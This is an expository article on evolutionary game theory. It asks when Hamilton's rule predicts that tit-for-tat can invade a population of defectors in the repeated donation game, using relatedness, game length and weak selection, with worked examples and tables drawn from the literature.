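# When Hamilton's rule decides whether reciprocal cooperation can invade: repeated games under weak selection

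## Hamilton's rule, repeated games and what it means to invade

Under Hamilton's rule, a trait that makes its carriers help others at a cost to themselves spreads when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r the relatedness between the two. Biologists also explain costly help by reciprocity, in which individuals who meet repeatedly can help those who helped them and stop helping those who did not. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. Reciprocity explains how cooperation persists better than how it begins. Where most individuals play tit-for-tat, a defector gains once and then gets nothing, so tit-for-tat can persist. But a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors bears the cost of cooperating at the first meeting and gets nothing back.

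Relatedness is the obvious candidate to explain how reciprocal cooperation gets started, because the relatives of a rare cooperator are likely to be cooperators too. It is less clear whether Hamilton's rule then correctly predicts when tit-for-tat can invade. In its simplest form, the rule applies to acts with fixed effects, but what a tit-for-tat player gives and gets depends on its partner.

### The repeated donation game

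The donation game is a one-round encounter between two players. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, where b > c > 0. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* lists the four possible payoffs: b − c each for two cooperators, 0 each for two defectors, and, when only one player cooperates, −c for the cooperator and b for the defector. Defecting always yields c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does, but both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect.

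In the repeated game, the same two players meet round after round. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual assumption that another round follows with a fixed continuation probability w, which the players don't control. A second round happens with probability w, a third with w², and so on, so the expected number of rounds is T = 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w). The running example uses b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, which gives T = 10.

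Always defect, the strategy that never cooperates, is the usual resident, meaning the strategy that nearly everyone plays before the newcomer arrives. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector cooperates once and never again. Over the whole game the expected payoffs are:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays always defect |
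|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | (b − c)T = 20 | −c = −1 |
| Always defect | b = 3 | 0 |

If pairs form at random and a fraction p of the population plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player earns 20p − (1 − p) on average and a defector earns 3p. Tit-for-tat earns more when p exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. In general, the threshold is c/[(b − c)(T − 1)]. An established minority can easily exceed this threshold, but a new mutant starts far below it, as one individual among perhaps millions.

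Boyd and Schonmann (2019) argue in *Relatedness and the evolution of cooperative institutions* that conditional cooperators may not be altruists when they are common, since a rare defector among them does worse than they do. When they are rare, they typically are altruists, because they lose fitness by starting to cooperate and never get the long-run benefit. Explaining how reciprocity starts therefore means explaining altruism, which is what Hamilton's rule is for.

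### Relatedness and the assumptions behind the rule

Hamilton's argument, as Boyd and Schonmann retell it, starts with helpers who meet partners at random. Their help reaches carriers and non-carriers of the helping gene alike, so it does not increase the gene's relative success, but only carriers bear the fitness cost. The gene can therefore spread only if carriers are more likely than non-carriers to receive help.

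P(C|C) is the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates, and P(C|D) is the chance that a defector's partner does. In the one-round game, a cooperator earns b·P(C|C) − c on average and a defector earns b·P(C|D). The difference is rb − c, where r = P(C|C) − P(C|D), which is how *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (van Veelen, 2018) defines relatedness. While cooperators are very rare, a defector almost never meets one, so r is effectively the chance that a cooperator's partner is also a cooperator. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation in the one-round game spreads when r is above 1/3.

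Hamilton measured r by common descent, as the probability that two individuals carry the same gene from a shared ancestor. The modern definition is statistical. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) defines relatedness in the general version of the rule as a regression coefficient that captures the association between the genotypes of social partners. Family ties produce this association, but so do limited dispersal and a shared preference for the same habitat.

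Population geneticists attacked Hamilton's rule in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to Boyd and Schonmann, it turned out that the rule predicts outcomes exactly only if there is no inbreeding, selection is weak and the effects of genes on fitness are additive. Boyd, who sat next to Hamilton at a conference in 1982, recalls him saying he was quite happy if the rule held only for weak selection and additive effects.

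Tit-for-tat makes payoffs non-additive. Payoffs are additive when switching from defection to cooperation changes a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does, a property that van Veelen calls equal gains from switching. In the running example, a player who switches from always defect to tit-for-tat loses 1 against a defector but gains 17 against a tit-for-tat player. If the effects of a player's own strategy (−1) and the partner's (+3) added up, two tit-for-tat players would earn 2 each, but they earn 20. The extra 18 is the synergy d, equal to (b − c)(T − 1).

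Applying rb > c with the values of b and c from the one-round game therefore doesn't reliably show whether tit-for-tat can invade. Those values require relatedness above 1/3, but Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013) report in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* that a very modest level is enough for tit-for-tat to spread from rarity. The exact formula for pairs confirms this. Some theorists keep the rule true by redefining its costs and benefits as statistical averages over the population.

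The two lines of thought share some history. Hamilton published the rule in 1964. Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism in 1971, and in 1981 Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the class of games that includes the repeated donation game. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, find that the two later papers showed less than their fame suggests. Trivers compared the payoffs of reciprocating and defecting over several rounds but offered no detailed game theory, and his animal examples (cleaner fish and warning calls) are not reciprocity in the strict sense. Axelrod and Hamilton relied on two computer tournaments that tit-for-tat won, and mentioned a wide range of species without specific evidence for any. They also addressed how reciprocity could get started, arguing, in Boyd and Schonmann's summary,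 that plausible levels of background relatedness and plausible lengths of interaction made it likely that tit-for-tat could increase when rare.

### Three questions about a new strategy

"Can reciprocity evolve?" may mean any of three things, and in the running example with random pairing the answers differ.

In the strict sense, a strategy invades if it increases when very rare in a large population. Nearly all partners are then defectors, so tit-for-tat gets a payoff of −1 while always defect gets 0, and tit-for-tat fails to invade. When relatives interact, the comparison must also include the occasional partner who plays tit-for-tat.

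Tit-for-tat resists defectors once it is common. Nearly all partners then play tit-for-tat, and against them a tit-for-tat player earns 20 while a defector earns 3. The general condition is (b − c)T > b, which simplifies to w > c/b, and here 0.9 exceeds 1/3. However, tit-for-tat does not resist every strategy. As Leimar and McNamara point out, a strategy of always cooperating does exactly as well as tit-for-tat in a tit-for-tat population, so selection does not remove it, and tit-for-tat is not an evolutionarily stable strategy by the standard definition.

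Another test is whether a single mutant is more likely to take over a finite population than a neutral mutant, whose strategy makes no difference to fitness. A neutral mutant takes over a population of N individuals with probability 1/N, because each individual's line is equally likely to be the one that survives. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), a review of cooperation on networks, uses this benchmark and counts cooperation as favoured by selection if its probability of taking over, called the fixation probability, is above 1/N. A strategy can pass this test and still fail the invasion test. For example, chance sometimes carries a few tit-for-tat players past the tipping point of 1/18, after which selection favours them. Under weak selection, a "one-third rule" determines whether this happens often enough to raise the fixation probability above 1/N.

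For additive payoffs and a constant r, the distinction hardly matters in a large population, since the advantage of cooperating is rb − c at every frequency. In Van Veelen's examples of group interactions where fitness rises linearly with the number of cooperators, cooperators in one population are behind by 0.128 both when rare and when common. In another population, with more assortment, they are ahead by 0.16 in both cases. Van Veelen then keeps the second population's structure but lets fitness rise with the square of the number of cooperators and raises the cost of cooperation slightly. Cooperators are now behind by 0.33 when rare and ahead by 0.45 when common. No single inequality with fixed b, c and r can match both results, and the same is true for tit-for-tat, which has a synergy of 18.

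### Two meanings of weak selection

Nearly every result that connects Hamilton's rule with repeated games assumes weak selection, a term with two meanings. Selection can be weak because the game has little influence on reproductive success, or because the mutant's strategy is very similar to the resident's, even if the game matters a good deal. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), a review of temporal and spatial effects, mentions both meanings.

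*The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) uses the small-influence meaning of weak selection. One can write an individual's fitness as 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the strength of selection, and let δ shrink towards zero. The mutant may differ from the resident by any amount. With δ = 0.001, the payoffs 20, −1, 3 and 0 become fitnesses of 1.020, 0.999, 1.003 and 1. The differences are now small, but their proportions have not changed, so the synergy is still nine times as large as the 2 that additive payoffs would have given a pair of cooperators.

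In the small-step meaning, the mutant's strategy differs only slightly from the residents'. For example, players might decide before each new partnership whether to use tit-for-tat, with probability x, or always defect. A player with probability x whose partner has probability y earns −x + 3y + 18xy on average, where 18xy is the synergy. When two mutants with x = 0.01 meet in a population of pure defectors, the additive part of each one's payoff is 0.02 and the synergy is 0.0018. The synergy is less than a tenth of the additive part, compared with nine times the additive part for full tit-for-tat players. With smaller steps it becomes negligible, because it depends on the product of two small numbers.

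So payoffs are nearly additive when mutations take small steps, but a small δ alone does not make them so. A paper that assumes "weak selection" therefore justifies additivity only if it means small steps. Birch defends Hamilton's framework by arguing that its causal assumptions, including additivity, are approximately true under this small-step kind of weak selection, which Hamilton believed was responsible for building up complex adaptations. That is a reasonable view of how an eye or a wing evolves. It is less obviously right for a mutation that turns a defector into a full tit-for-tat player, and a small δ does not make payoffs nearly additive for such a mutant. Boyd and Schonmann make this point about repeated games in groups, where linear approximations to fitness fail even though selection is weak.

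The notation adds to the confusion, because some papers call the small-step kind "δ-weak selection", where δ is the size of the step rather than the weight of the game.

### Computing relatedness as if there were no selection

A small δ does make it easier to find r. In principle, selection alters who lives with whom. If groups with many cooperators grow faster, cooperators will be in cooperative groups more often than ancestry alone would imply, and r will depend on the payoffs whose effect we are trying to predict. Under weak selection, migration and random drift rearrange groups much faster than selection can, so r can be found without the payoffs.

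In *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012), the distribution of the two types across groups settles in a time of order 1/m, where m is the fraction of individuals that migrate each generation, while selection changes a type's overall frequency at a rate of order δ. With m = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, groups reach their typical composition in tens of generations, whereas selection takes about a thousand to change the overall frequency substantially. One can therefore calculate the composition of groups with δ set to zero, then use it to determine which type has the higher fitness.

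A model with groups of n individuals shows how the calculation goes. Two individuals are identical by descent if their lines of ancestry meet in one ancestor before either line reaches a migrant. For this, neither of the two may have just migrated, which has probability (1 − m)². They must also either have the same parent, with probability 1/n, or have different parents who are themselves identical by descent. Hence r = (1 − m)² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)r], and solving for r gives

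r = (1 − m)² / [n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²],

the formula in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), the preprint of the work by Schonmann and colleagues. Groups of ten with 10% migration have r of about 0.30, and with 25% migration about 0.11. Neither payoffs nor δ appear anywhere in the formula. A field biologist can do the equivalent with genetic markers that have no effect on fitness, as *The Taylor-Frank method cannot be applied to some biologically important, continuous fitness functions* (2012) notes.

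The same paper adds that the separation of time scales yields the whole distribution of cooperators across groups, and that r is only the average of this distribution. The average is enough when payoffs are additive. In pairs it is enough even with synergy, at least for a rare strategy, because a player has one partner and r is the chance that this partner is of the same type. Larger groups with non-additive payoffs require the rest of the distribution too.

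Theorists still rely on the assumption of weak selection. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* examines an approach that its proponents had presented as not requiring this assumption. It finds that one application of the approach describes the various groups by a population average, which is justified only under weak selection. How much violating the assumption matters seems to vary from model to model. In *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry*, simulations with stronger selection supported the conclusions of the weak-selection analysis.

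If r is fixed and the population is infinite, δ does not affect which strategy wins. The change in a type's frequency p per generation is p(1 − p) times the difference in fitness between the types, divided by average fitness. The fitness difference is δ times the payoff difference, so doubling δ roughly doubles the speed of change without altering its direction. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* states the general result that the intensity of selection only rescales time in infinitely large populations.

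The condition that r is fixed matters here. When Schonmann and colleagues let migration and selection together shape the groups in a repeated public goods game, they found that the migration rate below which cooperators can invade depends on δ. In finite populations, chance also affects the outcome, and *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that results for weak selection do not in general carry over to stronger selection. The order of the approximations also matters, since *The limits of weak selection and large population size* shows that letting δ go to zero before the population grows large gives different expressions for the fixation probability than the reverse order.

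## Tit-for-tat against defection when partners may be relatives

Suppose a few tit-for-tat players appear in a large population of defectors. If they meet one another more often than they would by chance, their gains from repeated cooperation may outweigh their losses to defectors. How often they must meet for this to happen depends on b, c and the length of the game.

### The invasion condition

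The calculation uses lifetime payoffs, which are totals over all the rounds with one partner. As before, two tit-for-tat players each get (b − c)T = 20. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player gets −c = −1 and the defector gets b = 3. Two defectors each get 0.

While tit-for-tat is very rare, defectors almost always meet other defectors, so their average payoff is 0. A tit-for-tat player has a tit-for-tat partner with probability r and a defecting partner with probability 1 − r. Tit-for-tat therefore invades if

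r(b − c)T − (1 − r)c > 0.

Collecting the terms that contain r gives r[(b − c)T + c] > c, and so

r > c / [(b − c)T + c].

Since T = 1/(1 − w), multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 1 − w gives the same condition in terms of the continuation probability:

r > c(1 − w) / (b − cw).

In the running example the condition is 20r − (1 − r) > 0, so r must exceed 1/21, or about 4.8%. When the game has one round (T = 1, w = 0), both formulas reduce to Hamilton's r > c/b, so r must exceed 1/3 in the example. Ten expected rounds therefore reduce the required relatedness to a seventh of its one-round value.

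Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, reach the same algebra from a different starting point. Their w is the probability that a player already knows the partner's strategy, from experience or from watching the partner with others. Their version of tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers and known cooperators and refuses known defectors, so it loses an average of (1 − w)c per encounter with a defector. Their payoffs are the lifetime payoffs divided by T. This division does not change which strategy does better, so the formula also applies to players who learn about a partner they have never met.

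Repetition lowers the required relatedness only because tit-for-tat is conditional. Over T rounds, two tit-for-tat players gain T times as much as in one round, but a tit-for-tat player still loses only c to a defector. A player who always cooperates gains (b − c)T with another cooperator and loses cT to a defector, so T cancels and the condition is r > c/b however long the game lasts. In the running example, unconditional cooperators still need relatedness above 1/3 over ten rounds.

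### Longer games need fewer relatives

In the running example, the required relatedness falls from 1/3 when the expected number of rounds is one to 1/5 at two rounds, 1/11 at five, 1/21 at ten and 1/201 at a hundred. The first few extra rounds lower it the most. In long games the requirement is close to c/[(b − c)T], so doubling the expected number of rounds roughly halves it.

The curve never reaches zero, so without any tendency for tit-for-tat players to meet each other, no finite number of rounds lets them invade.

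The curve is higher when cooperation is less efficient. Ale and colleagues use b = 1.65 and c = 1 in their main illustration. With these values, r must exceed 0.61 for a single round and 0.13 for ten rounds. The ten-round threshold is nearly three times that in the running example.

Solving the condition for T shows how many rounds a given level of relatedness calls for:

T > c(1 − r) / [r(b − c)].

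With b = 3 and c = 1, full siblings (r = 1/2) can cooperate even in a single round. First cousins (r = 1/8) need more than 3.5 expected rounds, and second cousins (r = 1/32) need more than 15.5. Limited migration can have the same effect as known kinship. In groups of ten where a quarter of individuals migrate each generation, the formula for identity by descent gives r of about 0.11, and about four rounds are enough. In groups of a hundred with 10% migration, r is about 0.04 and the game must last about twelve rounds.

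Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, treat relatedness of 2% to about 10% as biologically relevant. In the running example, these values correspond to 24.5 and 4.5 rounds, respectively. Many animals that live in stable groups meet the same individuals far more often than that, which is why Schonmann and Boyd call kinship an "easy solution" to the problem of starting reciprocity between pairs. The figures assume that partners who help each other aren't also competing for the same few places in the group. Such local competition can cancel the benefit of helping.

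### Hamilton's rule over a lifetime

The inequality r[(b − c)T + c] > c still has the form of Hamilton's rule. The cost is c, which a tit-for-tat player incurs in the first round with any partner. The benefit is (b − c)T + c, the difference between earning (b − c)T with another tit-for-tat player and losing c to a defector. In the running example, the cost is 1 and the benefit is 21, so r must exceed 1/21.

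Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player receives 3 × 10 = 30 from a tit-for-tat partner. It also loses 1 by cooperating in each of the nine rounds after the first, when it would have defected against a defector. Subtracting these 9 from the 30 gives the 21, which also equals the one-round benefit of 3 plus the synergy of 18.

Hamilton's rule still correctly predicts whether a rare tit-for-tat player can invade a repeated game, provided we measure costs and benefits over whole relationships before checking whether relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. If we use the cost and benefit of a single act, the threshold comes out seven times too high.

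The lifetime version is less useful as a shortcut, however, because finding the benefit of 21 requires working out the payoffs of the repeated game, and the invasion condition follows from those payoffs without Hamilton's rule.

### When tit-for-tat is no longer rare

The calculation so far covers only the first few carriers of tit-for-tat. As the strategy spreads, the calculation must also include the chance that an unrelated partner plays it. In *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, Marshall assumes that a player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If a fraction p of the population plays tit-for-tat, the probability of having a tit-for-tat partner is r + (1 − r)p for a tit-for-tat player and (1 − r)p for a defector. These probabilities differ by r at every frequency.

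A tit-for-tat player now earns [r + (1 − r)p](b − c)T − (1 − r)(1 − p)c on average, and a defector earns (1 − r)pb. Subtracting the second payoff from the first and separating the opening round from the later ones gives the condition for tit-for-tat to increase:

rb − c + [r + (1 − r)p](b − c)(T − 1) > 0.

The part rb − c is Hamilton's rule for a single round. The remaining part is the probability that the partner also plays tit-for-tat, multiplied by the synergy d, the value of all the rounds after the first. When p = 0, the condition reduces to the invasion condition.

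Marshall derives a relatedness threshold for any two-strategy game, building on work in which the biologist David Queller added the term d to the donation game. Marshall applies the threshold to single rounds, where d can be negative. In the most widely used prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Then d = 3 − 5 − 0 + 1 = −1, so two cooperators each earn 1 less than the separate effects of cooperating would add up to. Over ten rounds of tit-for-tat, d becomes +17, so repetition can create a strong synergy even where a single round has none.

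With r = 0, the condition reduces to the barrier for random pairing, which is 1/18, or 5.6%, in the running example. Even when relatedness is too low for tit-for-tat to invade, it lowers this barrier. With r = 0.02, tit-for-tat increases once its share exceeds about 3.3%. The barrier falls to about 0.9% at r = 0.04 and disappears at r = 1/21.

The advantage of tit-for-tat grows with p because d is positive. If tit-for-tat can invade, it therefore spreads until it replaces always defect, and no stable mixture of the two is possible. The spread may be very slow at first. With r = 0.05, just above the threshold, tit-for-tat is ahead by only 0.05 when rare, compared with about 17 when nearly universal. If δ = 0.001, the early fitness advantage is 0.00005 per generation, and tit-for-tat would need about 14,000 generations to double its frequency. Meeting the invasion condition by a small margin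 may therefore matter little in a real population, where chance strongly affects rare types.

The same condition also shows when tit-for-tat stops being altruistic. It can be written as

r[b + (1 − p)d] > c − pd,

where the right-hand side is the net cost of playing tit-for-tat if partners were unrelated. In the running example this cost is 1 − 18p. It is 1 when tit-for-tat is absent, 0 when p = 1/18 and negative above that. Marshall reserves "strong altruism" for behaviour with a positive fitness cost. By that standard, tit-for-tat is strongly altruistic only below the barrier, and relatives matter most during this stage.

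### The condition w > c/b

When nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat and partners are unrelated, the condition reduces to w > c/b, the requirement for resisting defectors. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but the chance of meeting again (w) does not substitute for relatedness (r). In a one-round donation game, r > c/b lets cooperation both invade and persist, whereas w > c/b only lets tit-for-tat persist among unrelated partners, and always defect is also stable.

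Ale and colleagues plot both conditions on a graph of r against w. One line marks where tit-for-tat becomes stable, and a higher line marks where always defect stops being stable. Between the lines, both strategies are stable, so whichever is common stays common. For b = 1.65, c = 1 and no relatedness, this region runs from w = 0.61 to w = 1. With r = 0.1, it runs from about 0.56 to about 0.93. As r rises to c/b, the two lines meet and the region disappears. A small amount of relatedness only slightly lowers the w at which tit-for-tat becomes stable, but it makes always defect unstable in sufficiently long games.

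Relatedness helps a rare tit-for-tat player and hurts a rare defector, because it makes each more likely to meet its own kind. Tit-for-tat players gain from those meetings, but defectors gain nothing from each other and lose a chance to exploit a cooperator. In the running example, a tit-for-tat player earns 20, while a rare defector among tit-for-tat players earns 3(1 − r). Defectors who arrive as a cluster therefore do worse than a defector who arrives alone.

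### What the discount measures in biology

In evolutionary models, the discount factor w reflects how much a later round contributes to reproductive success, viewed from the first round, rather than impatience, which it often represents in models of human bargaining. The simplest reason for discounting is that there may be no later round, because either partner may die or move away. If each partner survives from one round to the next with probability 0.96 and two survivors stay within reach of each other with probability 0.977, then w is about 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.977 = 0.9.

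A player who loses a partner may find another and start again. This doesn't change the condition as long as partnerships end for reasons unrelated to strategy and each new partner is a fellow carrier with the same probability r. Tit-for-tat players and defectors then have the same number of partnerships on average, so the strategy that earns more in one partnership also earns more over several.

When benefits take the form of offspring, population growth adds a further discount, because an offspring born later makes up a smaller share of a larger population. If the population grows by a factor g between rounds and the partnership survives with probability s, the weight of the next round is w = s/g. T is then the total weight of all rounds, including the first, which equals the average number of rounds only if population size is constant. With s = 0.9 and constant size, T is 10. Growth of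 5% per round reduces w to about 0.857 and T to 7, which raises the required relatedness in the running example from 1/21 to 1/15. If the population shrinks by 5% per round, T is 19 and the required relatedness falls to 1/39.

The formula also holds when the number of rounds is fixed. In *Unifying the Theories of Inclusive Fitness and Reciprocal Altruism*, Fletcher and Zwick (2006) let tit-for-tat and always defect play exactly ten rounds, with b = 4, c = 1 and a baseline payoff of 1 per player in each round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 40 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14. The synergy is 40 − 14 − 9 + 10 = 27, which equals (b − c)(T − 1) with T = 10.

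A fixed and a random ending give the same result because, apart from the baseline, only one of the four payoffs depends on the length of the game. Two tit-for-tat players earn (b − c)T on average, where T is the average number of rounds. If either player is a defector, cooperation ends after the first round. A game that always lasts ten rounds, one that ends with probability 0.1 after each round, and one that lasts either one round or nineteen with equal probability all have T = 10 and require the same relatedness. This equivalence assumes only two strategies, neither of which can count rounds. If players know which round is last, a strategy that defects in that round can exploit tit-for-tat. Occasional mistakes would also change the payoff of two tit-for-tat players.

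Fletcher and Zwick point out that the lifetime payoffs no longer form a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns a higher payoff against either kind of partner. Over ten rounds, a player whose partner plays tit-for-tat earns 40 by playing tit-for-tat and 14 by always defecting. If the partner always defects, the player earns 9 by playing tit-for-tat and 10 by always defecting. Each player therefore does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

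### How Axelrod and Hamilton started reciprocity

Axelrod and Hamilton knew that always defect resists invasion by any strategy whose carriers arrive one at a time, and they suggested two ways around this, one of which was kinship. As Marshall notes, they proposed that altruism among kin could have been an early stage in the evolution of reciprocal cooperation. Selection can favour even unconditional help among close relatives, so genes for cooperation can spread before reciprocity exists. Selection can then favour individuals who continue to help only those who help in return, and this conditional help can extend to less closely related or unrelated partners.

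Their other route was clustering. A small group of tit-for-tat players can be too few for most defectors ever to meet them, while its members still have a noticeable share of their interactions with each other. Axelrod illustrated this with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.9. Two defectors earn 10 each over the game. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, getting 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others on average, and 30 against another tit-for-tat player. If a share r of a tit-for-tat player's interactions is within the cluster, tit-for-tat earns more than the resident defectors when

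30r + 9(1 − r) > 10,

which again gives r > 1/21. Axelrod rounded this to 5%.

The threshold is identical to that in the running example because invasion depends on just two differences. In both games a pair of tit-for-tat players earns 20 more per player than a pair of defectors, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a defector earns 1 less. The temptation to exploit tit-for-tat is greater with Axelrod's payoffs, but a rare tit-for-tat player's prospects don't depend on it, since hardly any defector gets the opportunity. It does affect the barrier when partners are unrelated:

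| | Running example | Axelrod's payoffs | Fletcher and Zwick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat with always defect | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Always defect with tit-for-tat | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Always defect with always defect | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Relatedness needed to invade | 1/21 | 1/21 | 1/31 |
| Barrier without relatives | 1/18 | 1/17 | 1/27 |

Axelrod also varied the length of the game. With w = 0.5, more than a fifth of a tit-for-tat player's interactions must be within the cluster for tit-for-tat to invade. With w = 0.99654, half of all games last more than 200 rounds, the average is about 289, and the required share falls to about 1 in 580. Axelrod's rougher figure of one in a thousand is slightly too low.

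Members of a cluster need not be relatives. Axelrod's example was a business school class whose graduates learn to reciprocate and then often deal with one another's firms. Ale and colleagues similarly treat r as a measure of how often like meets like, whatever the cause. For genes, though, the cause matters in practice, because a new mutation starts in one individual and its other early carriers are that individual's descendants. Unrelated carriers are therefore unlikely to form a cluster, but relatives can form one without any coincidence. Strategies that spread by teaching or imitation can form clusters more easily.

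Later work supports the general conclusion that a little assortment has a large effect in a repeated game. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* develops a theory that combines repetition with assortment, and finds that only a small amount of assortment is needed for the combination to favour high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies. This combination seems especially relevant to people, who often meet the same partners again in fluid populations that still have some structure.

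### Why relatedness is enough for pairs

The invasion condition depends only on b, c, T and r. Each player in a pair has only one partner, so r determines the probability of earning 20 rather than −1 in the running example, and therefore the average payoff. The condition for tit-for-tat is therefore the same in two populations with the same r between partners, even if they differ in family structure, migration and group size.

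When a tit-for-tat player has several partners at once, average relatedness is no longer enough to predict how long cooperation lasts. Suppose the player has two partners and on average a tenth of them are fellow carriers, so r is 0.1. There may be a 20% chance that exactly one partner is a carrier, or a 10% chance that both are. If cooperation continues only when everyone cooperates, it always collapses in the first case and survives a tenth of the time in the second.

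For pairs, biologists can make a prediction from a field estimate of relatedness and a rough idea of b, c and T. Boyd and Schonmann value the theory of pairwise reciprocity because it can be combined with what is known about typical levels of relatedness.

The prediction may overstate how easily reciprocity evolves. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, observe that the explanation would seem to apply to many vertebrates that live in groups, yet reciprocity is very rare among them. They also doubt that it fully accounts for reciprocity between pairs of people, which third parties often regulate by enforcing social norms. The algebra is sound, so the problem must lie in its assumptions. Real partners may gain less from helping than b = 3 and c = 1 suggest, or may compete for the same resources. Many animals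 may also lack the memory and recognition that tit-for-tat requires. And the calculation starts with a mutant that already plays tit-for-tat in full, without considering how likely such a mutant is to appear.

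## Strategies that change by small steps

A population of defectors might also become cooperative gradually, through mutants that each differ only slightly from the residents. This is the small-step kind of weak selection. In this case, repetition no longer lowers the relatedness a cooperative mutant needs to invade pure defectors. The condition is rb > c for any number of rounds, where r is relatedness and b and c are the benefit and cost of a single act.

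### Slightly cooperative mutants among defectors

A player with a reactive strategy responds only to the partner's last move. The strategy consists of three probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, after the partner cooperated (α), and after the partner defected (β). All three are 0 for always defect. For tit-for-tat, the first-round chance and α are 1, and β is 0.

Suppose a mutant among pure defectors cooperates in the first round with probability 0.01 and has α = 0.01. In the running example, its opening move lowers its own payoff by 0.01 on average and raises its partner's by 0.03. A resident partner never reciprocates. A fellow mutant reciprocates in the second round with probability 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 11,000, which hardly affects the payoffs. The mutant therefore gains about 0.03r from fellow mutants and loses 0.01, so it needs relatedness r of about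 1/3 to invade, compared with 1/21 for a full tit-for-tat mutant.

If a mutation raises β instead, its carrier also cooperates occasionally in the later rounds. With β = 0.01 and nine expected rounds after the first, this lowers the mutant's expected payoff by 0.09 and raises its partner's by 0.27. Repetition multiplies the cost and the benefit by the same number, so the required relatedness is still 1/3. A mutation that raises only α has no effect, because defectors never give the mutant any cooperation to reciprocate.

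The threshold falls as the steps get larger. Suppose again that a player uses tit-for-tat with probability x, chosen before each partnership, and otherwise always defects. A rare mutant of this kind invades a population of defectors if r exceeds 1/(3 + 18x). This threshold is 0.31 for x = 0.01, 0.21 for x = 0.1, 0.08 for x = 0.5 and 1/21 (about 0.05) for x = 1.

A mutant can also differ greatly from the residents while behaving almost exactly like them. Take a player who cooperates in the first round with probability 0.01 but then always copies the partner. It loses only 0.01 to a defector. When it meets a fellow mutant, the 1% chance of cooperation carries through all ten expected rounds, so each of them earns 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The mutant invades if 0.2r > 0.01(1 − r), which again gives r > 1/21. What lowers the threshold is the mutant's response to cooperation, and not how often it cooperates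 first. For mutants with β = 0, the condition is

r > c(1 − wα) / (b − cwα),

whatever the first-round chance. In the running example:

| Chance of answering cooperation (α) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness needed to invade | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.216 | 0.087 | 0.048 |

Small mutations might build up a strong response to cooperation before anyone cooperates. Players who never cooperate first and never cooperate after defection never use α, so selection doesn't act on it and it can drift upwards. Once α is above 0.37 in the running example, residents return cooperation often enough for a slightly cooperative mutant to gain even among unrelated players. But this route can fail if players sometimes cooperate by mistake, because selection then acts on α and, among unrelated players, lowers it while it is below 0.37.

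### When residents already respond

Suppose now that residents and mutants respond to cooperation equally strongly. A player is then more likely by α − β to cooperate after the partner cooperated than after the partner defected. One extra act of cooperation raises the partner's expected cooperation in the next round by

ρ = w(α − β),

where w allows for the chance that there is no next round. The partner's extra cooperation then raises the first player's by ρ in turn, and so on. In total, the first player's cooperation rises by 1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … and the partner's by ρ + ρ³ + ρ⁵ + …, which is ρ times as much. This makes ρ the response coefficient, the total rise in the partner's cooperation for each unit by which one's own rises. For tit-for-tat it equals w, or 0.9 in the running example.

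For each unit of extra cooperation, the actor pays c and gets ρb back, a net effect of −c + ρb. The partner gains b and pays ρc for its response, a net effect of b − ρc. Hamilton's method weights the effect on the partner by relatedness and adds it to the effect on the actor:

(−c + ρb) + r(b − ρc) > 0.

Collecting the terms in b and c gives

(r + ρ)b > (1 + rρ)c.

If nobody responds (ρ = 0), the condition is Hamilton's rule. If partners are unrelated (r = 0), it becomes b/c > 1/ρ, so responses alone can favour more cooperation.

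With r = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the ratio b/c must exceed 1.03/0.4 = 2.575, which the running example's ratio of 3 does. That ratio would be too low with only one of the two, since relatedness of 0.1 alone requires a ratio above 10 and a response of 0.3 alone requires one above 3.33. In the example, an extra unit of cooperation costs the actor 1 and brings back 0.9, a net loss of 0.1. The partner gains 3 and incurs a cost of 0.3 by responding, a net gain of 2.7. Weighted by relatedness, this gain counts as 0.27, which outweighs the actor's loss.

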